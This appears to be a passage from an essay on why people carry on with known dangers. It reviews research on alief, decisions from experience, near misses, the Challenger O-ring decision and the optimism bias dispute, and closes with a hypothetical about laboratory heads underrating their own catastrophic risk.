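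Other evidence also counts against the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports reruns of 20 randomly chosen published studies, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate. Time may well have a small effect on how people describe their actions, but that effect is far too small to explain why someone can discuss the end of humanity calmly.

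The risk-as-feelings hypothesis is only slightly weaker without this theory. Breznitz found that volunteers had lower heart rates when the shock was further off, and this result does not depend on whether they thought about it more abstractly. People can also be unmoved by dangers that are close. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people feel little fear of cars, cigarettes or hamburgers even when they accept that these are dangerous, perhaps because evolution did not prepare them to fear such things. Familiarity may also explain this, since repetition wears down fear.

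### The glass walkway and the carpeted one

People can also fear something they know to be safe, which is the opposite of the smoker's calm. Tamar Szabó Gendler's philosophy paper *Alief and Belief* (2008) describes a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. He believes the glass will hold, or he would not have stepped onto it, yet he trembles and wants to get off. Gendler says he believes he is safe but has an *alief* that he is in danger. An alief is an automatic response that combines a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an urge to act. It depends on habit and association, so it doesn't go away when the visitor reads an engineer's certificate that the walkway is safe.

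In the reverse case, an inspector tells a second visitor that the supports have cracked and that one crossing in a hundred will end in a fall. She has no reason to doubt him and says she accepts the figure. But this walkway has walls, a carpet and soft lighting, like a hotel corridor. She believes she is in danger, but her surroundings make her feel safe, so she may well walk across if there is a café at the far end.

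The man on the glass must push himself to go on, which many visitors manage, but the woman in the corridor is already walking and has to stop herself with no fear to help her. Loewenstein and colleagues mention a view, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, that emotions serve to interrupt what a person is doing and turn their attention to something more urgent. If that is right, a danger that arouses no fear won't interrupt anyone. People who carry on with a risky project are usually in the woman's position, because carrying on is the default.

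The nearest experimental case is a card game that Antonio Damasio and his colleagues gave to patients with damage to the front of the brain. Players drew cards from four decks to win pretend money. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Healthy players learned to avoid the costly decks, and their skin showed a stress response just before they reached for one. The patients showed no such response, returned to the costly decks sooner after a loss than healthy players did, and often went bankrupt, although they reportedly wanted to win and understood the game.

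These patients seem to have known the danger but gone on because they did not feel it. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that the injury may also have impaired something else. They add that fearlessness lost the patients money only because of how Damasio had set up the decks. If the frightening decks had paid better in the long run, the patients would have beaten everyone else. The game shows that fear can stop people when knowledge does not, but it is not evidence that fear generally stops them at the right moment.

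In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that people facing a catastrophe have the knowledge they need but do not believe what they know. He takes an example from Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, yet when it came it seemed almost ordinary. Dupuy concludes that better information will not be enough, and that to prevent a catastrophe people must learn to think of it as something that is going to happen.

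Dupuy would say that the woman has only heard and repeated the figure of one in a hundred, while Gendler would say that she believes it but has an alief that she is safe. We could not find out who is right by pulling up the carpet to show her the cracks. If she ran, Gendler could say that the sight had frightened her, and Dupuy could say that it had finally made her believe.

A bet would be better evidence of what she believes. We could offer to buy a ticket from her that pays us $1,000 if the next visitor falls. If the chance of a fall is one in a hundred, selling the ticket exposes her to an expected loss of $10. If she would sell it for 50 cents, Dupuy is right about her, because she is betting as if the chance were one in 2,000 or less. If she insists on at least $10 and still walks on to the café, she believes the risk but does not feel it as danger. The householders who insured against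 floods only after living through one look more like the second case, since experience mattered even among people who gave disaster the same odds. That evidence is suggestive at best, because they only stated those odds and did not bet on them.

Some philosophers, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, would reject this choice. He thinks that believing something means having a set of tendencies to act, feel and speak in certain ways. The woman has some of them and lacks others, so on his view there is no further fact about whether she really believes in the danger. He may be right about the word "believe", but offering her the ticket would still help show what might change her behaviour. If she sells it for too little, better evidence about the cracks might, but if she prices it correctly, more evidence won't, and a locked gate or a view of the drop would serve her better.

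A bet on human extinction would fail for the same reason as the eclipse bet, and everyday decisions reveal little about whether someone believes her own estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within twenty years at 10% still has good reason to save for a pension, because on her estimate there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in that time. Her saving therefore doesn't show that she disbelieves her number, though Dupuy might take it as a sign that she does.

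## How safe experience makes a known risk count for less

The woman on the carpeted walkway would probably feel even safer if she had already crossed it fifty times. She would have learned little about the cracks from those crossings, because at a rate of one fall in every hundred crossings, about 60% of people who cross fifty times are unharmed. Safe experience can still strongly affect what people do. Psychologists have measured this effect by comparing people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learn them by trying it.

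### Reading the odds and learning them by trying

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles for small sums of money. Half read a description of the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw only two buttons on a screen. Clicking a button showed a random outcome from its gamble, and these students could click for free as often as they liked before making one choice for real.

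One of the six problems was a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who clicked. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, though only 25 people in each group faced any one problem. The readers acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and the clickers acted as if they were less likely. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

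Much of this effect comes from small samples. The typical student clicked only 15 times, or about seven times per button, and almost half the time, an outcome with a 10% chance does not appear in seven draws. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 students who clicked saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Small samples also lead more people to underestimate a rare risk than to overestimate it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, they will see two losses each on average, but about 392 will see one or none, and only about 323 will see three or more.

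The other possible cause is underweighting, in which people know roughly how often a rare outcome happens but give it too little weight when they choose. One reason may be that they rely on recent experience, which seldom includes a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues could predict 75% of the clickers' choices from the second half of their draws, but only 59% from the first half. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a dispute over whether underweighting is needed to explain the gap, since Fox and Hadar had suggested in 2006 that small samples explained all of it.

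The best evidence comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), in which Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, which is far less than in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one, and in those choices it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of trials, people chose without having seen every possible outcome. But small samples cannot be the whole explanation, because a gap remained in choices where people's samples closely matched the true odds.

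The two causes apply to different people. Someone who has never seen a dam fail may not realise that dams like hers can, because her experience is too small a sample. An engineer who has calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 already knows about the danger. If years without a collapse make her bolder, it must be because she gives less weight to a risk she knows about.

### Warnings that come after safe experience

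Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested people who had both a warning and their own experience to go on. Volunteers chose between two buttons a hundred times. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance, on each press, of losing $15. Half the volunteers read a warning that stated this chance before they began, and the rest read it after fifty presses, with a note that the risk had been there from the start.

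In one version, the screen also showed what the other button would have paid, so by the halfway point both groups had seen the same fifty safe outcomes and read the same warning. From then on, the people warned late still chose the risky button 80% of the time, compared with 53% for the people warned early. These figures exclude the few who saw the $15 loss. Another version postponed any loss until the end of the session so that the researchers could count everyone, and the results were similar, at 71% and 46%.

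The order should make no difference to someone who weighs all the evidence equally. People tended to repeat their earlier choices, which explains part of the effect. But Barron and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of it came from people giving less weight to the late warning. This doesn't mean the people warned late chose badly, since the risky button paid more on average (about 11.5 cents a press). The experiment shows only that safe experience weakens a warning, even when the warning gives the exact odds.

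The same thing may have happened with cisapride, a stomach drug that already had about five million American users when regulators ordered a prominent warning on its label in 1995. After the warning, use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. But the repeat users had a better reason to keep taking it, because they knew the drug suited them.

Nobody has lived through a catastrophe that struck everyone. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used a similar lack of experience to explain why global warming frightened so few people at the time. She argued that people come to feel at risk either by suffering harm or by reading statistics about it, and that suffering harm makes them feel it much more strongly. Rare dangers therefore worry people too little most of the time and too much just after they strike. She relied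 partly on construal level theory, which has done badly in later tests, but her point about personal experience does not depend on it.

Her argument seems to conflict with the finding that people who read the odds give rare outcomes too much weight. One likely explanation is that the students in Haifa had only the description to go on. A person who reads about a future pandemic or a hotter climate has also lived through thousands of ordinary days, so they are more like the volunteers who were warned after fifty safe presses.

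### Near misses and fading fear

A safe record often includes events that nearly ended badly. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that managers count near misses as successes, so they learn little from them and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk, which the researchers attribute to a lower sense of risk.

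A near miss can reassure people or alarm them, depending on how they interpret it. In an abstract that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin report that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Someone who sees the same event as a disaster that almost happened should become more careful. Reassurance seems to be the usual response. People are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, according to an article published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists.

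Fear can also fade through repetition alone. Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, had 160 people wear virtual-reality headsets and ride a simulated lift to a plank several hundred feet above the ground. In each of 15 rounds, they rated their anxiety and excitement, then had 20 seconds to walk as far along the plank as they liked. Over the rounds, they walked further while their anxiety and excitement fell. People whose feelings faded faster tended to increase their risk-taking faster, but their initial anxiety did not predict how quickly they did so.

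Haj-Ali and colleagues did not preregister the study, and a correlation between fading fear and growing boldness can't show which caused the other. The volunteers were never in danger and may have become surer of this with each round, so the risk they believed they faced may have fallen along with their fear. Surgeons and pilots could not do their jobs if some of their fear didn't fade in the same way. Fading fear becomes a problem when the danger stays the same and fear had kept people careful.

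### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The company Morton Thiokol had built its two booster rockets in segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep burning gas from escaping. If both failed, the shuttle and its crew would almost certainly be lost.

The design did not allow for hot gas reaching the rings, but in November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Damage became common from 1984. Thiokol and the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, studied it and decided that a ring could lose a good deal more rubber and still seal. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot behind a primary ring, which meant gas had got past it. That April, gas burned through a primary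 ring in a nozzle joint and eroded the secondary ring behind it. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches because of the joint, then waived it for every flight up to Challenger.

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued against launching with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the January 1985 flight. Managers at Marshall objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended the launch.

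The engineers had better evidence than they managed to show that night. The discussion centred on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, also considered the flights without damage. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

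The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely the shuttle was to fail. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that their estimates ran from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman also cited a count of almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. He thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

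Feynman noticed that NASA often accepted a risk because it had flown with the same risk before and nothing had gone wrong. When an O-ring burned only a third of the way through, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not meant to burn at all, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

### Gradual acceptance or pressure to launch

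In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of why NASA kept flying with damaged seals. After years with the documents and interviews, she concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. She also concluded that they had come to accept damage that the original design ruled out, and she called this the normalization of deviance.

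According to Vaughan, the same sequence kept repeating. Engineers found damage, reported it as a possible danger, analysed it, and concluded that the joint would still work. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and people then compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted instead of with the original design. No single step looked reckless to the people who took it. By January 1986, the managers on the call sincerely thought the joint was an acceptable risk.

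Others put more blame on pressure to launch. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990 but flew only nine in 1985. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly testified that engineers usually had to prove a launch was safe, but that night had to prove it was unsafe. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation. In his memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), he accuses managers at both organisations of serious misconduct. The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the engineers' objections.

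Vaughan thought pressure had become part of how everyone at NASA worked, including the engineers, so nobody had to order a colleague to ignore a danger. She put the silence towards senior officials down to rules about what had to be reported to them, not to a cover-up. She also pointed out that Thiokol's case against launching was weak by NASA's usual standards. One of the company's charts showed gas had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to count against blaming the cold.

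Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than it explains the last evening. Between 1981 and 1985 many people accepted the damage, including engineers who later opposed the launch, and it is hard to believe that all of them knew they were gambling with the crew's lives. But when Thiokol's managers came back to the call on the last evening, they had no new test results. They had mainly learned that their customer was unhappy. In the inequality b > f × r × d × L, normalization had lowered most people's estimate of d, and pressure then raised b for the few who had to decide. Neither normalization nor pressure is enough to explain the engineers who told Feynman that the rate was about 1 in 100. They had not come to think the shuttle was safe, but they went on building and launching it.

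NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and the damage let in hot gas during re-entry. All seven astronauts died. The design requirements prohibited such strikes, but foam had come off on most earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. They turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work, blamed both the acceptance of foam strikes and pressure to keep to a schedule. It found that engineers once again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

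### What 24 safe flights were worth

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If p is the chance of losing the shuttle on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)^24.

At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99 to the power 24, or 79%. At the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000, it is almost 100%. The safe record was therefore only 1.27 times as likely at the managers' rate as at the engineers'. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely before the first flight should have put the chance that the managers were right at 56% after the 24th. Evidence favouring the managers' rate by 20 to 1 would have required about 300 safe flights in a row. Of the 135 flights eventually flown, two ended in the loss of a shuttle, or about 1 in 68.

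This calculation overstates the support for the managers' estimate, because it counts only whether the crew came back. Suppose that eroded O-rings were twice as likely on a shuttle with the engineers' failure rate as on one with the managers' rate. A single eroded ring would then favour the engineers' estimate by a factor of 2, which outweighs the evidence from all 24 safe landings. The near misses that made people at NASA feel safer should have worried them more than the landings reassured them.

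A safe record is good evidence when there have been enough trials to measure the failure rate in question, when the next trial will be like the earlier ones, and when any failure would have shown up in the record. Commercial aviation meets these conditions fairly well. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, enough to show very low accident rates by counting accidents. The space shuttle had flown far too few times for this, and Challenger launched with its booster joints more than 20°F colder than on any earlier shuttle flight.

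A catastrophe that left no observers could never show up in the historical record. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the chance of extinction each year was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. A safe record, however long, is therefore no evidence that the danger was small.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning. In a story by John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. He could only have observed his own survival, yet he would surely be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Even if survival counts as evidence, it is very weak evidence when a danger is new. Twenty-four years without an extinction would favour the lower rate by a factor of 1.27, the same as the shuttle's 24 flights.

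## Optimism bias and the dispute over whether it exists

NASA's managers thought losing a shuttle was far less likely than it turned out to be. Earlier safe landings may have misled them, but many psychologists would also suspect optimism bias. Daniel Kahneman thought it might be the most significant cognitive bias. Since 2011, though, a group of critics has argued that much of the evidence for it comes from faulty measurement.

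The dispute concerns two kinds of optimism. Absolute optimism means judging one's prospects to be better than an objective standard indicates. A smoker shows it if she puts her chance of lung cancer at 2% when the rate among smokers like her is 15%. Comparative optimism means rating one's own prospects as better than other people's. If she instead puts her own chance at 20% and the average smoker's at 40%, she overestimates her own risk but is still comparatively optimistic.

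### Better off than average

Neil Weinstein started this field of research in 1980, when he asked 258 American college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to own a home or live past 80, and less likely to suffer misfortunes. According to a summary by the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning, most thought they were less likely than the average classmate to develop a drinking problem or have a heart attack before 40.

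Any one of these students might have been right. But the average of everyone's risk must equal the average risk, so if a group as a whole rates itself safer than average, it seems that some of its members must be mistaken. Later researchers mostly asked the question on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely), and treated an average answer below zero for a misfortune as a sign of optimism.

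Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all can produce such an average. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people will get a disease, and that everyone can foresee their own fate. The 95 who will stay healthy know that they have no risk, so they answer −3. The five who will fall ill answer +3. The average is

(95 × (−3) + 5 × 3) / 100 = −2.7.

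This looks like extreme optimism, although nobody is wrong. The average would be zero only if each of the five answered +57, but the scale stops at +3.

People cannot foresee whether they will get a disease, but Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that a weaker form of the problem arises whenever people know something that sets their own risk apart, such as a family history of the disease. When a misfortune is rare, most people really are at below-average risk, because a high-risk minority pulls the average up. Small samples add to the problem because they can miss that minority. If a disease affects one person in 20, a group of 20 people has a 36% chance of including nobody who will get it.

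The same caution applies to a large set of surveys from the first wave of COVID-19. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* reports that the share of people who thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus ranged from 49% in Switzerland to 63% in Italy. Some of them were surely too optimistic. But if nurses and bus drivers ran much higher risks than everyone else, most people's risk could have been below average.

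Rare good events can help separate the two explanations. Optimists should think they are more likely than others to experience such events, whereas the statistical explanation predicts that people will appear pessimistic about them, because most people never experience them. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students in Cardiff about 40 events, most of them taken or adapted from Weinstein's list, with some of the good ones made rarer. On a scale from −5 to +5, where negative answers meant "less likely than the average student", the average answer was −0.32 for bad events, which looks optimistic, and −0.46 for good events, which looks pessimistic. The students thought they were less likely than average to marry a millionaire and more likely to break a bone.

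The students' beliefs about how often each event happens accounted for 58% of the differences between events. Their desire for an event to happen predicted nothing further by itself. In four more studies, Harris and colleagues again found no optimism after allowing for the statistical problems. In two of those studies, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

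Weinstein and three co-authors had answered the earlier criticism in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They argued that the criticism applies mainly to group averages of comparative judgements, and that researchers can also measure optimism in other ways, such as calculating a person's actual risk and checking whether she underestimates it. In an American survey of 14,426 women, about 44% put their risk of breast cancer below the level calculated from their risk factors, and 12% put it above. The calculation leaves out some of what a woman knows about herself, but the lopsided result is much better evidence of optimism than an average of −0.32.

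### Learning from good and bad news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked how people stay optimistic when facts contradict their optimism. They scanned the brains of 19 volunteers while showing them descriptions of 80 misfortunes, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. The volunteers estimated their own chance of experiencing each one, then saw the average probability for people in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated their chances again.

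If the average was lower than the volunteer's first estimate, the researchers counted it as good news, and if it was higher, as bad news. They then measured how far the volunteer changed the estimate. In their illustration, the average chance of cancer is 30%. Someone who first said 40% comes down to 31%, nine-tenths of the way to the average, while someone who first said 10% goes up only to 14%, a fifth of the way.

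Fifteen of the 19 volunteers changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. For each extra percentage point of error in their first estimate, they changed it by an average of 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 after bad. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting the bad news does not explain the difference. In the more optimistic volunteers, activity in one region at the front of the brain followed the size of the bad-news errors less closely, though a sample of 19 is too small for a firm conclusion.

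An asymmetry of this size could mislead someone who received perfectly balanced evidence. Imagine a dam inspector who puts the chance of a collapse at 20%. A reassuring reading suggests a figure 10 points lower, and she comes down by 7.2 points to 12.8%. The next reading suggests a figure 10 points above her new estimate, and she goes up by 3.3 points to 16.1%. The two readings pointed equally far in opposite directions, but she has ended up almost four points more confident in the dam. (The volunteers were estimating their own misfortunes, so this is an extrapolation.)

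### An argument about the updating task

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the asymmetry was another statistical artefact. They compared people's answers with those of an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes' theorem to revise probabilities in light of evidence, and found no sign of optimistic updating in five experiments.

The comparison matters because people estimate the average risk as well as their own. Suppose a woman puts her chance of being robbed at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and the average person's at 40% (2 to 3). She thinks her odds are a sixth of the average. She then learns that the average chance is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If she still thinks her odds are a sixth of the average, they become 1 to 14, and her estimate of her own risk falls to 6.7%. This is a correct response to good news, since the average risk is lower than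 she thought. But because 30% is higher than her first estimate of 10%, the researchers would have recorded that she received bad news and moved the wrong way.

Garrett and Sharot (2014) had already looked into this in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*. They asked 32 people to estimate both their own risk and the average person's. Overall, 84% put their own risk lower than the average. When they classified news as good or bad by comparing it with each person's estimate of the average, people still updated their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad news.

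Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied to Shah and colleagues in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. Using data from 32 people, they found that participants departed further from the ideal reasoner after bad news than after good. They also objected to a simulation in which Shah and colleagues had produced asymmetric updating from perfectly rational agents. Nearly all of those agents believed that they were at lower risk than average, with odds about 0.7 times the average person's. The equivalent figure for the real participants was 1.12, which was too close to 1 to produce the effect.

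Garrett and Sharot also objected to the choice of events. Shah and colleagues had found that people updated more after good news when the events were bad, but more after bad news when the events were pleasant. Garrett and Sharot pointed out that most of the true figures in those experiments were low. If the true figure is 20% on a scale from 0 to 100, a guess can be up to 80 points too high but only 20 points too low, so people have more room to move down than up. Moving down is good news about a burglary and bad news about a promotion, so the low figures alone could explain both results. When Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who answered at random, they got the same reversal in all 1,000 runs. It disappeared when the true figures were centred on the middle of the scale.

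Garrett and Sharot then ran the experiment with everyday events that could happen in the coming month, chosen so that their true probabilities centred on 50%. The 142 participants changed their estimates for unpleasant events by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the gap was less than one point (8.7 against 7.8) but still statistically significant. The study had excluded 56 other people whose answers suggested depression, so the result describes only people without such signs.

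The critics then tested events that hardly anyone cares about. If people update their beliefs unevenly even about these, wanting a good future can't be the reason. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, found this pattern in three preregistered experiments with 300 people, but they also reported that the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

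In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) tried to replicate the bias that Burton and colleagues had reported, using 100 people and neutral events such as buying laundry detergent within two weeks. Their main analysis found no difference between upward and downward revisions of people's estimates. They attributed the earlier result to the events' low true probabilities, which averaged about 30%, and criticised Burton and colleagues for leaving a fourth experiment out of their pooled results. With all 500 people included, three of four supplementary analyses showed no significant bias.

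That reanalysis is less decisive than it sounds. The three analyses narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the fourth passed it easily. In Garrett and Sharot's new data, two alternative methods showed people moving their estimates up more than down, and another showed the opposite. They had not preregistered their study, so we can't independently verify which analysis came first. The same 100 people seem to have no bias, an upward bias or a downward bias depending on the formula, which supports Burton and colleagues' criticism of the methods, even if Garrett and Sharot are right about the low figures.

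### When people feel threatened

Some of the more persuasive evidence for the asymmetry comes from an experiment in which it disappeared under threat. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told 19 people that they would soon have to give a speech in front of judges, and told another 16 that they would write a short essay that no one would judge. The people expecting the speech took in bad news better and no longer favoured good news. The improvement correlated with their anxiety and with how much they sweated. The researchers saw the same pattern in firefighters on duty, whose stress varied naturally.

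The speech was unrelated to the misfortunes the volunteers were judging, and they were randomly assigned to expect it or not. A flaw in the scale or the list of events should have affected both groups alike, so an artefact probably doesn't explain the difference, although the groups were very small.

Researchers in France later compared 65 people tested during the COVID-19 pandemic with 58 tested before it or after its restrictions ended. The asymmetry between responses to good and bad news faded during the pandemic and had returned by June 2022. This time, people had become less responsive to good news but no more responsive to bad news. Fear and hardship may therefore weaken optimism in more than one way. If so, people who feel safe when a warning arrives, as most do after years without an accident, will be the most inclined to play it down.

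Neither side has persuaded the other. Both accept that a poorly designed updating task can show a bias where none exists, but they disagree about whether the original task was poorly designed. The asymmetry is probably real for ordinary misfortunes, because it appeared with centred figures and disappeared under threat. But it is modest, and much of the evidence comes from Sharot's own group. Her team excluded events with a probability below 10%, so we can't infer from these experiments how people would revise a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

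### Forecasts and what came of them

A simpler test is to check whether people's forecasts come true. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, they expected to need 34 days but took 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could.

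In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a task to take less time than it does, even when one knows that similar tasks have usually overrun. When Buehler and his colleagues asked students to think aloud, the students talked mostly about their plans and hardly at all about their past experience. People who predicted how long someone else would take overestimated the time, so the optimism was specific to a person's own work.

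Professionals with large budgets do not clearly do better. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Almost nine in ten had cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. A later study by Flyvbjerg and other colleagues found an average overrun of 96% for 245 large dams. The median was 27%, so a minority of dams with very large overruns had raised the average.

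These comparisons avoid the problem with Weinstein's scale, but they don't prove that the planners were sincerely optimistic. Flyvbjerg himself concluded that many of the transport forecasters had lied to get their projects approved. He reasoned that people making honest mistakes should learn from them, yet the forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have objected that he measured overruns from early budgets, so later changes in a project's scope counted as errors in the estimate.

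Choosing between projects can also produce overruns without lies or optimism. Suppose a government has five designs for a bridge, each of which would really cost $100 million. The engineers' estimates are fair, and each is equally likely to be $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. If the government picks the design with the lowest estimate, there is an 87% chance that the estimate is $80 million, and the bridge will then run 25% over budget. Similarly, a technology that gets built because it had the lowest risk estimate of the options would tend to be more dangerous than estimated. This problem doesn't affect the students' theses, because nobody selected them for being quick to finish.

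Most of this evidence is about time and money. An engineer who is too optimistic about a deadline may still judge the danger correctly. But an optimistic schedule can create danger later, when the work falls behind and managers have a reason to skip tests. The shuttle programme was far behind its planned flight rate when NASA launched Challenger.

### Entering a contest that most people lose

New businesses fail often enough that it should discourage their founders. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg reported a survey of almost 3,000 Americans who had recently become business owners. Some 81% gave their own business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, but only 39% gave a typical business like theirs odds that high.

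The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether such beliefs lead people to enter overcrowded markets. In their 1999 experiment, players in groups of a dozen or more each decided, without talking to one another, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every entrant below them lost $10. If nine players entered a market with room for four, the five losers lost $50 in total, so the entrants as a group made nothing.

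The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on the players' scores on puzzles or a trivia quiz in others. More people entered when skill counted. A taste for gambling can't explain this, because the same people played both kinds of round. The effect was strongest among volunteers who had signed up knowing that skill would matter. So many of them entered that the entrants as a group usually lost money.

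The players also predicted how many others would enter, and their predictions were fairly good. Many expected the average entrant to lose and entered anyway. Camerer and Lovallo argued that each player thought about his own ability but forgot that his rivals had also come because they were good at quizzes, so he did not think the danger to the group applied to him.

### A disaster that would strike everyone

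Comparative optimism about becoming a victim can't explain why people carry on with something that might kill everyone. A smoker can believe she is less likely than other people to get lung cancer, but everyone's risk of dying in an extinction would be the same. People could still be too optimistic in absolute terms, but without a base rate for extinction, nobody could show this by comparing their estimates with a true figure.

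People can still believe that their own project is safer than the rest. Suppose five laboratories are each working on a machine that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, independently of the others. The chance that at least one machine does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If the head of one laboratory judges the other four correctly but puts her own risk at 2%, she will estimate the overall danger at 36%, which is alarming and not far from the true figure.

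Her error is in d, the difference made by carrying on. If she stopped, the other four machines would still pose an overall risk of 34.4%. She thinks her work adds 1.3 percentage points to this, but it adds 6.6. All five heads could make the same mistake about their own laboratories. They could then agree in public that humanity was in serious danger and still go back to work, each believing that almost all the danger came from the others.

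*Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* cites a review by Marie Helweg-Larsen and James Shepperd, who found that comparative optimism is weaker when people have no control over an event or have experienced it before. These findings give reason to expect the head of a laboratory to be too optimistic about her own machine, because she has more control over it than over anyone else's and has no experience of an extinction.

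Being too hopeful about one's own work differs from thinking it better than other people's. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call the first overestimation and the second overplacement, and they found that people often show one without the other. On hard tests, people tend to overestimate their own scores but rank themselves below others, because they know how badly they struggled and assume that others struggled less. On easy tests, they do the reverse. Developers who find it hard to make their technology safe might therefore underrate its danger and still think that a rival's is safer.

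One could find out by asking the heads of all five laboratories to estimate the risk from their own machine and from each of the others. Harris and Hahn's objection would have little force here, because the answers would be probabilities instead of points on a short scale, and the sample would include everyone. The safest laboratory might deserve a low figure, but if all five heads gave about 2% for their own machine and 10% for everyone else's, at least four would have to be wrong about at least one machine.

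## Motivated reasoning and wishful thinking

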